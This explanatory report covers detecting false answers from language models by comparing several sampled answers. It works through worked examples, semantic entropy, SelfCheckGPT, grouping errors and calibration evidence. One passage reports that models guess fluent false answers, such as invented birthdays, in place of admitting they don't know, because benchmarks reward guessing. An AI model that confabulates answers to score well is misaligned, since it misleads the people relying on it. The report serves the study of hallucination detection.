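# Detecting false answers from disagreement among a language model's samples, and the effect of the number of samples

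## How can a model's own answers show that one of them is false?

Large language models are programs that continue text, and people now use them to answer questions. Some of their answers are fluent, specific and false, and researchers call these hallucinations. Checking each answer against a reliable source takes time, and for many questions nobody has a source at hand. One family of detectors instead asks the model the same question several times and compares the sampled answers. These detectors treat agreement as a sign of truth and disagreement as a sign of error. At least three different rules fit the description people often give of this method, "the answer that the fewest samples share is false". The rules flag different answers and behave differently as the number of samples grows.

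### Why the same question yields different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. Each step depends on the tokens already chosen, so one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. In this report, a *sample* is one complete answer drawn this way, independently of the other answers to the same prompt.

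A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model must complete a sentence with a year (treated as a single token, for simplicity) and gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token. So agreement among samples depends partly on the temperature, which has nothing to do with the question.

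Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should produce the same text every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers at temperature 0 to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. All 1,000 texts gave the same birth date for Feynman. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. This kind of variation is a poor measure of how a model's probability is spread over possible answers, so detectors draw their samples at a temperature above 0.

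The detector measures disagreement among the model's samples. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain this disagreement with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread almost evenly across many professions. Samples about Messi will then repeat the same facts, while samples about John Smith will contradict one another.

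In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn from other text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for any given person. If a model spread its probability evenly over the year, ten samples would all differ about 88% of the time, though real models spread it less evenly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to how most benchmarks are scored. A correct answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess can only help.

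In another of their examples, the same model was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The word has one D. Few wrong answers were plausible, so the model repeated them, and even the more common answer was false. A model can also give the same false answer in every sample (a self-consistent error), which leaves no disagreement to detect.

### Three rules, applied to ten samples

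Suppose someone asks a model what year a small town's railway station opened and draws ten samples. Six give 1874, three give 1878 and one gives 1921. Each set of samples with the same answer is an *answer group*, and the fraction of samples in a group is its *agreement share*. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both 1878 and 1921 are *minority answers* because their groups are smaller than the largest, and 1921, which has the smallest group, is the *least-agreed answer*.

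Most detectors also involve a *main answer*, which is the answer the user will read and the one being checked. The software usually generates it with little or no randomness, then compares it with the samples. Suppose it is 1874 here. The main answer often matches the largest group, but it need not, because choosing the most probable token at every step does not always lead to the most probable final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give the example of a word problem about a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The model answered at temperature 0 that the stops were 40 miles apart, while two sampled solutions gave the correct distance of 25 miles.

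The **any-disagreement rule** flags the main answer if at least one sample contradicts it. Four of the ten samples contradict 1874, so the rule flags it.

The **agreement-threshold rule** flags the main answer if its agreement share falls below a fixed level. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) call the simplest version of this share the exact match rate, which is the number of samples identical to the main answer divided by the number of samples. For the answer 1874, the rate is 6/10, so the rule flags it at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. At a threshold of 1, the rule is the same as the any-disagreement rule, because a single mismatch brings the share below 1.

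The **smallest-group rule** flags the least common answer as false. In the ten samples, it flags 1921 but not 1874 or 1878. Unlike the first two rules, which check the main answer, it checks an answer the user may never have seen.

No rule uses the true year, so the flags are the same whatever that year is. The true year determines whether the flags are correct, as the table shows for a main answer of 1874 and a threshold of 0.5.

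| True year | Any-disagreement rule (judges 1874) | Agreement-threshold rule (judges 1874) | Smallest-group rule (judges 1921) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | flags a true answer | passes a true answer | flags a false answer |
| 1878 | flags a false answer | passes a false answer | flags a false answer |
| 1921 | flags a false answer | passes a false answer | flags the true answer |
| some other year | flags a false answer | passes a false answer | flags a false answer |

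The smallest-group rule is right in three rows out of four, but in two of those three the main answer is false and the rule does not flag it. The rows are also not equally likely. The rule needs a convention for unanimous samples and for ties. If all ten samples agree, the only group is both the largest and the smallest, and a sensible version of the rule flags nothing. If every sample differs, as with the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, all the groups tie for smallest.

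### Where the idea came from, and what it needs

Comparing a model's samples began as a way to get better answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took a majority vote over the final answers, which raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that accuracy tended to be higher when a larger share of the samples agreed on the winning answer, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. From 2023, researchers built detectors on that observation, including SelfCheckGPT.

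Both uses assume that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do, which Wang and colleagues state as a hypothesis. Where this holds, voting can select the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a right answer with a probability of only 30%. If the remaining 70% is spread over many different wrong answers, the right one still forms the largest group. But a group's size is evidence that its answer is true only to the extent that errors scatter. In the station example, 1878 also has 30% of the samples, but it loses because 60% gave the same other year. If 1878 is the true year, the vote returns a false answer, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts it.

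The method is attractive because it needs no reference text and no access to the model's internals. Bouchard and Chauhan call a detector "zero-resource" if it works without source documents, known correct answers or the internet. They also distinguish black-box methods like this one, which compare only the texts of several answers, from white-box methods, which use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. The drawback is that the model must generate extra answers. Manakul and colleagues produced each main answer at temperature 0 and then drew 20 samples at temperature 1, so they generated 21 answers to check one.

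Access to models' internals has become more limited since then. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on, and developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the temperature, and on the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rejects any request that sets it to a non-default value. A user of these models can still ask the same question ten times and compare the replies, but can't request a main answer at temperature 0, so the main answer has to be another ordinary sample.

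### How to score a detector

Researchers test a detector on answers they have already labeled true or false and count how many of each it flags. *Precision* is the fraction of flagged answers that are false. *Recall* is the fraction of false answers that the detector flags. The *base rate* is the fraction of all answers in the data that are false, and it strongly affects precision.

The next table shows how a hypothetical detector performs on two sets of 1,000 answers. In both sets, it flags 80% of the false answers and mistakenly flags 20% of the true ones.

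| | 750 of 1,000 answers false | 250 of 1,000 answers false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers with a flag | 600 | 200 |
| False answers without a flag | 150 | 50 |
| True answers with a flag | 50 | 150 |
| True answers without a flag | 200 | 600 |
| Precision | 600/650 = 92% | 200/350 = 57% |
| Recall | 600/750 = 80% | 200/250 = 80% |

The detector treats each kind of answer in exactly the same way in both columns. Its precision still drops from 92% to 57%, because the second set has fewer false answers to catch and more true ones to flag by mistake. Write r for recall, f for the fraction of true answers that the detector flags, and b for the base rate. Then

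precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the flags are random, r equals f and the precision equals b, which is 75% on the first set.

Precision and recall also shift with the threshold, but two other measures cover all thresholds at once. Both need a suspicion score for each answer, such as 1 minus the agreement share. The first, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random true one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and two true answers score 0.4 and 0. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

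The second measure, *AUC-PR*, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the most suspicious answer and average the precision at each false answer. For the five answers above, those precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. Adding nine copies of each true answer leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the same proportion of pairs is ranked correctly. The AUC-PR falls to 0.74, because ten true answers now rank above the last false one and the precision there is 3/13. Chance level for AUC-PR equals the share of positive items (those the detector is looking for, here false answers), so it varies between datasets.

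Published scores show the same effect. Manakul and colleagues had the model GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand; 73% contained something false. On a scale of 0 to 100, their best detector had an AUC-PR of 93.42 for finding the false sentences, where chance was 72.96. For finding the true sentences it had 67.09, where chance was 27.04. The first score is higher but only about 20 points above chance, while the second is about 40 points above. The AUROC would be the same for both tasks, because they use the same ranking of the sentences in opposite order.

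They also tested the same detector on a narrower task, finding only the seriously wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up. It scored 53.19, against a chance level of 29.72. Part of the drop comes from the lower base rate and part from the harder task, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributes.

The smallest-group rule flags the odd answers out, which have a high base rate of being false. The station opened in only one year, so at most one of the three answer groups can be true. Flagging one of the three groups at random would be right at least two-thirds of the time.

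## How is agreement measured when the wording differs?

The ten samples in the station example were bare years, which are easy to group. Most samples are sentences, such as "It opened in 1874" or "The station dates from 1874". A letter-by-letter comparison would put these two in different groups, so a detector needs a test of whether two texts give the same answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this test limits the detectors more than the formula that turns the comparisons into a score.

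### Exact match after normalization

When answers are short, software can convert each one to a standard form and check whether the results are identical. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) gives rules for several types of answer. For numbers, the software removes units and thousands separators and accepts a difference of up to one part in a million. For short phrases, it ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles, so "The Cure" matches "cure", but "NYC" doesn't match "New York City".

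Dates are harder because some are more precise than others. Chejarla's rule lets a missing month or day match anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. The software groups samples in the order the model produced them, comparing each with the first member of every existing group. A sample that matches none of them starts a new group. If "2000" comes first, all three dates land in one group and count as complete agreement. If it comes last, 1 January and 2 February have already started separate groups, and "2000" joins the first, leaving the other date as an outlier. Chejarla's experiments didn't use the date rule, so they don't show how often the order of the samples changes the result.

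### Entailment in both directions

For full sentences, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) replaced matching with a test of entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two samples belong in the same group if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. The single word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, so the method puts the question in front of each answer before comparing them.

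Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language-inference model, to decide whether two samples agree. It labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software compares each pair in both directions and groups the samples together only if the label is "entailment" both times. Ten samples need at most 45 comparisons, and usually fewer, because each new sample is compared with only one member of each group. When the researchers checked 300 answers by hand, the test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also uses this method with a DeBERTa-large model.

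### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can make the same decision. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters.

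The judge can also see all the samples at once and group them. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, instructs the judge to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Two different drugs from the same class fit both instructions. The study accepts that several groupings may be valid, depending on how broadly an answer is defined. For a detector, though, the choice of grouping determines whether the second drug counts as a minority answer.

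### Semantic entropy

Once the samples are in groups, a detector can apply one of the three rules or summarize the groups in a single number. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the best-known of these numbers, semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of answer group c, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all groups. With the agreement shares from the station example as probabilities, the calculation is

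−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30.

Grouping answers by meaning can greatly reduce the entropy. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped together.

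There are two ways to obtain p(c). The original method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a sample to get the probability of that text, then adds up the probabilities of the texts in each group. Long texts get very small products, so Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, and rescale the group totals to add up to 1. Suppose the token probabilities put the three station years at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.02. Rescaled, they become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The entropy is then 0.76 instead of 0.90, because 1921 turned up more often among the ten samples than expected from its probability.

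Many commercial models don't offer the access this method needs, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of such detectors, calls gray-box access. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a *discrete* version that uses the agreement shares as the probabilities, as in the first calculation. They found that it performed about as well. With few samples, however, its result tends to be too low, because answers that don't appear in the samples add nothing to the sum.

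Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer. Counting the groups also works fairly well. Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 groups among ten samples when the model got a TriviaQA question wrong and 1.89 when it got one right. On TriviaQA, the count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the count had 0.66 and semantic entropy had 0.77.

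Semantic entropy is a score for the whole question, so it doesn't identify which answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect what they call confabulations, which are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. An even split between the two has an entropy of 0.69, whichever answer the user receives. In the station example, the entropy is 0.90 whether the main answer is 1874 or 1921, even though six samples gave 1874 and only one gave 1921.

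Entropy can therefore rank questions differently from the agreement-threshold rule. A five-five split has lower entropy than the six-three-one split (0.69 against 0.90), so it ranks as more reliable by entropy. But if the main answer comes from the largest group, its agreement share is 0.5 in the five-five split and 0.6 in the six-three-one split, which reverses the ranking.

### SelfCheckGPT: checking long answers sentence by sentence

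Two biographies of the same person almost never match as a whole, because each contains dozens of claims. SelfCheckGPT therefore compares each sentence of the main answer with all N = 20 samples, instead of sorting whole passages into groups. Each sentence gets its own suspicion score, so the method identifies the part of the answer that may be false. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison.

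The **entailment score** uses a DeBERTa model. For each sample, the model reads the sample and the sentence and produces a raw score for entailment, e, and one for contradiction, c. The software converts these into a probability and averages it over the samples:

P(contradiction) = exp(c) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

entailment score = (1/N) × Σ P(contradiction)

If e is 1 and c is 3, the probability is 0.88. The formula leaves out the model's neutral label, so even a sample that never mentions the claim contributes some value between 0 and 1.

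The **prompt score** asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The score is again the average:

prompt score = (1/N) × Σ x

where x is the value for one sample.

The **unigram (max) score** only counts tokens. The software pools the 20 samples and the main answer and divides the number of times each token occurs by the total number of tokens. The result is the token's estimated probability, p, and the sentence gets the score of its rarest token:

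unigram score = the largest value of −ln p among the tokens in the sentence

The passages averaged about 185 tokens, so 21 texts of that length contain about 3,900. A token that occurs once in every text scores 5.2, and a token that occurs only in the main answer scores 8.3.

Of the five, this score comes closest to a least-agreed detector for long text, since it is based on whatever the fewest samples share. Unlike the smallest-group rule, it checks the main answer, and it compares words instead of answers, so an unusual but correct synonym can score as high as an invented birthplace. A wrong birth year can go undetected if the samples mention the same year for another event. Counting longer runs of tokens preserves more of the context but made the results worse.

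The two remaining scores also compare meaning. BERTScore measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. The question-answering score turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same choices.

Manakul and colleagues tested all five on the 1,908 sentences from their GPT-3 passages. They had labeled 39.9% of the sentences as entirely made up, 33.1% as partly false and 27.0% as accurate, and they counted the first two groups as false. The table gives the AUC-PR on a scale of 0 to 100.

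| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 27.04 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 |
| Unigram (max) | 85.63 | 58.47 |
| Entailment | 92.50 | 66.08 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | 83.21 | 53.97 |

Counting rare words detects false sentences about 13 points better than chance, compared with 11 for question answering and 9 for BERTScore. The entailment and prompt scores are both about 20 points better than chance. The prompt score does slightly better than the entailment score but takes much more computation, because checking 1,908 sentences against 20 samples each means asking the judge 38,160 questions. Manakul and colleagues considered the entailment score more practical.

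They also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article. The prompt score's AUC-PR barely changed for false sentences (93.59) but rose to 73.11 for true ones. So GPT-3's own samples were almost as useful as a short reference text for finding errors in these passages.

### Comparing facts in long texts

A sentence can contain a correct birthplace and a wrong birth year. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, therefore break long answers down into facts with three parts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model first lists the people, things and relations in the main answer, then extracts the facts from each sentence. It uses the same lists to extract facts from the samples, so that the same fact appears in the same form. The suspicion score of a fact is

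1 − (number of samples that contain the fact / number of samples).

A fact's score is 1 minus the agreement share, the fraction of samples that contain the fact, so a fact in 3 of 20 samples scores 0.85. If the fact is the name of Smith's band, a sample that leaves out the band raises the score as much as one that names a different band. In two other versions, a language model judges whether each sample's extracted facts or its text support the fact, so the wording can differ.

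A sentence's score is either the average or the highest score of its facts. These sentence scores gave results close to SelfCheckGPT's. Giving a language model the list of suspicious facts raised the factual content of its corrected text by 35.5%, compared with 10.6% for a list of suspicious sentences.

Farquhar and colleagues used another method for biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. Resampling a sentence didn't work well, because one sample might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Instead, the researchers split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they had a language model write six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This turns a long text into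 short answers, but the questions sometimes didn't address the claim's main point, and this was the main source of errors.

### Results on more recent models

The SelfCheckGPT results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced GPT-3. Tests on newer models mostly use AUROC, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, drew ten samples per question from three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their version of SelfCheckGPT, which counts the samples that support the main answer, had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86 on TriviaQA but only 0.61 to 0.68 on SQuAD, where each question comes with the passage containing the answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.67 to 0.71 on SQuAD.

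*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores in a broader test, which used five samples and four open models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. The entailment score's AUROC, averaged over the question-answering datasets, was between 0.63 and 0.74, and semantic entropy's was between 0.59 and 0.66. On maths word problems, semantic entropy was close to chance for both Llama models (0.51 and 0.52).

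Chejarla's results were better, possibly because the software compares only the final number. Discrete semantic entropy with ten samples averaged 0.78 across eight open models and six question sets, including the two maths sets that Li and colleagues used. Two worked solutions can reach the same number by different steps, and an entailment test on the full text may count them as different answers.

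### What grouping errors do to a detector

The next table shows how mistakes in grouping affect the ten station samples. The main answer is 1874.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Semantic entropy | Agreement share of 1874 | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 1921 |
| One "1874" split off | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1921 and the split-off "1874" |
| 1921 merged with 1874 | 7, 3 | 0.61 | 0.7 | 1878 |
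| 1878 merged with 1874 | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 1921 |

A paraphrase that ends up in its own group becomes a false outlier. This is especially harmful if all ten samples say 1874, because a single split then makes the any-disagreement rule flag a unanimous answer. The smallest-group rule flags the paraphrase, which is false only if 1874 is the wrong year. Merging different answers hides a real outlier. In the third row, 1921 is merged into the largest group, so the smallest-group rule flags 1878 instead.

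Entailment models tend to separate answers that mean the same thing. Hoche and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. The entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29 on a scale where 1 means the same answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a similar failure on a question about the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. The short answers didn't entail those details, so the software separated the samples and the entropy rose almost to its maximum. The remedy was to extract the short answer from each sample before grouping. This leaves the invented details unchecked, which is acceptable only if the user needs only the capital.

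General-purpose sentence encoders turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. They tend to treat answers with similar wording as equivalent even when the facts differ. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact. The average similarity between the original and altered versions was 0.91, because nearly all the words were the same.

Sometimes the right grouping depends on the question. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, one sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software treated the answers as disagreeing, though most readers would not. For the biographies, they used a looser test that requires entailment in only one direction, provided neither text contradicts the other. This test has the same weakness as Chejarla's date rule,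 because "1998" can match two different days in 1998.

Estimates of how often these mistakes occur vary with the data. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that entailment grouping was 94% accurate in an audit of 100 questions with ten samples each. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), three grouping methods had a pairwise agreement with human annotators of 0.79 to 0.89. At 0.89, about five of the 45 pairs among ten samples are wrong, which can result from separating a single paraphrase from a group of six.

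Better grouping of the same samples improves detection. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones farther away. The encoder improved existing detectors in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest detector without it.

Variation in style may also look like disagreement. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on TriviaQA questions. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.79 to between 0.88 and 0.89 with three methods that train only a small set of added parameters, and to 0.84 when they trained the whole model. Accuracy on that dataset rose by only a few percentage points. Across the experiments with the three lighter methods, detection was better when answer lengths varied less. Showing a Llama model examples of short answers in the prompt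 did not improve detection in this way on TriviaQA, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

In the second row of the table above, two groups tie for smallest. Flagging both catches 1921 but also flags one of the samples with the answer 1874, while flagging neither misses 1921. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it uses only the group sizes, but it often gives different questions the same score. Five samples can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so the discrete version has at most seven possible values. Chejarla broke such ties using the confidence that the models stated in words, which raised the average AUROC with ten samples from 0.78 to 0.83.

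A refusal such as "I don't know" makes no claim, so it can't be false. If nine samples give 1874 and one is a refusal, a smallest-group rule without an exception for refusals flags the refusal. Refusals are also hard to group. In the 94% audit, most errors came from differently worded statements of ignorance that the software had put in separate groups. For GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Li and colleagues excluded refusals from their evaluation, so their scores apply only to questions the model tried to answer.

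Judges also give unusable replies. Suppose a judge compares a claim with 20 samples and replies "yes" 12 times, "no" 4 times and something unusable 4 times. SelfCheckGPT counts each unusable reply as 0.5, for a score of 6/20, or 0.30. Sawczyn and colleagues leave such replies out, for a score of 4/16, or 0.25. With a threshold between the two values, only the first method flags the claim. Chejarla's system counts an unreadable answer as neither agreement nor disagreement. It acts automatically only if every answer is readable and all of them match, and otherwise escalates the case. Unreadable answers rarely caused escalation, since only 0.18% of main answers were still unreadable after one request to restate them.

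## Are minority answers usually false?

The smallest-group rule flags an answer because few samples share it. Even if the grouping is perfect, the flag is correct only if the answer is false. Two arguments suggest that rare answers are usually false: most of the answers to a question must be wrong, and the model is least confident in its rare answers. Both arguments depend on conditions that some questions and models don't meet.

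### Counting the groups

At most one of the three years in the station example can be right. In general, if a question has exactly one right answer, at least k − 1 of its k answer groups are false.

If the samples fall into k groups by answer, the k − 1 answers outside the largest group are minority answers. All of them are false if the largest group is right or if the right answer never came up. If the right answer came up but lost the vote, one minority answer is true and the other k − 2 are false. With ten groups, for example, at least eight of the nine minority answers are false. The argument is weakest when the samples split between two answers, as they did between G12C and G12D in the sotorasib example, because the only minority answer may be the true one.

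The smallest-group rule flags only the answer that the fewest samples gave, so it errs only when that answer is correct. On a yes-or-no question, there is only one minority answer, so when the samples split, the rule is right exactly as often as a majority vote.

Percentages also depend on whether we count groups or samples. If the station opened in 1878, one of the two minority groups is false (50%), but only one of the four minority samples is false (25%). The studies below use both kinds of count.

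### Agreement as a measure of confidence

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. If the agreement share were calibrated, an answer that appeared in 1 sample out of 10 would be right about 10% of the time, and flagging such answers as false would have a precision of about 90%. Answers like 1878, with a share of 0.3, would be false 70% of the time.

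The shares for one question always add up to 1, so all groups can be calibrated only if the right answer is among the samples every time. In practice it is sometimes missing, so a group's chance of being right is, on average, lower than its share. But the shortfall need not be the same for every group. Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 80% of the samples, and this answer is right only half the time. The right answer could then be among the other 20% of the samples on up to half of the questions, which would make a minority answer's chance of being right much higher than its share.

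The same reasoning limits how often minority answers can be right when the most common answer is calibrated. Suppose the most common answer has a share of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The right answer is then among the others at most 40% of the time. If there are two others, they are right at most 20% of the time on average, which is also their average share. So grading only the most common answer still provides some information about the rest.

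### Tests of the most common answer

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. To make the set hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped the answers by string matching, and graded the most frequent answer to each question.

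Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. OpenAI's o1-preview was the best calibrated, with accuracy roughly equal to frequency, and larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions. The limit above implies that o1-preview's minority answers were right, on average, no more often than their share of the samples. This is an inference, because Wei and colleagues did not grade minority answers. String matching also counts paraphrases as different answers, which makes the most common answer look rarer than it is.

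In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in longer answers to legal questions. They turned posts from a legal advice forum into 100 short scenarios and set each in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each query, cite a law and summarize it. Each model answered each query ten times at temperature 0. Two lawyers compared each model's most frequent response to each query with the actual law, grading 900 responses in total.

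About 54% of these responses contained a hallucination, and 36% contained a major one. The more often a response appeared among the ten samples, the less often it was false. Frequency had a Spearman correlation (a measure of how closely two rankings match) of −0.891 with the hallucination rate and −0.939 with the rate of major hallucinations. The correlations were weaker for GPT-4o alone (−0.596 and −0.624). All of these correlations use the average rate at each frequency, so they overstate how well frequency predicts whether a single response is false.

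Curran and colleagues counted two responses as the same only if they matched word for word, so some of the disagreement was only in wording. Even so, more frequent responses tended to be more accurate. When all ten responses differed, the lawyers graded the first in alphabetical order, which was a minority answer. The study has no grades for other minority answers.

### Estimates for minority answers

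Researchers rarely report how often minority answers are false. The closest evidence comes from training methods that use votes in place of an answer key. These methods label the majority answer right and some or all of the others wrong, and their developers check afterwards how often the labels were correct.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, came close to testing the smallest-group rule. They had Llama-3 8B write eight solutions to each maths problem, then trained it to prefer a solution with the most common final answer over one with the least common. They drew eight more samples at a higher temperature to find answers to reject, and discarded problems where the most common answer had too few votes.

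To check whether votes tracked accuracy, they calculated Somers' D, which measures how well one ranking predicts another. It is the proportion of pairs ranked in the right order minus the proportion ranked in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no association. Somers' D was 0.80 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 0.68 on the competition problems of MATH and 0.92 on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. If only pairs of one right and one wrong answer count, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the three values would correspond to AUROCs of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.96.

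These values are higher than most of the detector scores in the previous section, but the task was easier because Prasad and colleagues included only the most and least common answers to each question. Somers' D measures only the ranking, so it doesn't give the percentage of the least common answers that are false.

Another of their results puts an upper limit on that percentage. For MATH, they used the answer key to measure c − r, where c is the accuracy of the preferred answers and r is the accuracy of the rejected ones. If the two answers to a problem differ, at most one is right, so c + r can't exceed 1. With c − r = 0.57, for example, r is at most (1 − 0.57)/2, or about 0.22. The last column of the table gives this limit for each threshold.

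| Minimum share of votes for the most common answer | Training pairs | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Rejected answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,700 | 18 | at least 59% |
| 0.3 | 2,400 | 44 | at least 72% |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 57 | at least 78% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 68 | at least 84% |

The least common answer is thus safer to treat as false when most samples agree on another answer. With eight samples, a threshold of 0.1 excludes nothing, not even problems where all eight answers differ and the "most common" and "least common" answers have one vote each. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves about a tenth of the pairs. The extra samples at a higher temperature may also have made the rejected answers worse than those in an ordinary set of samples.

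Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, treated every minority answer as false. Their method draws 64 samples per question and gives a reward of 1 to each sample that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. Before training, the most common answer was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given.

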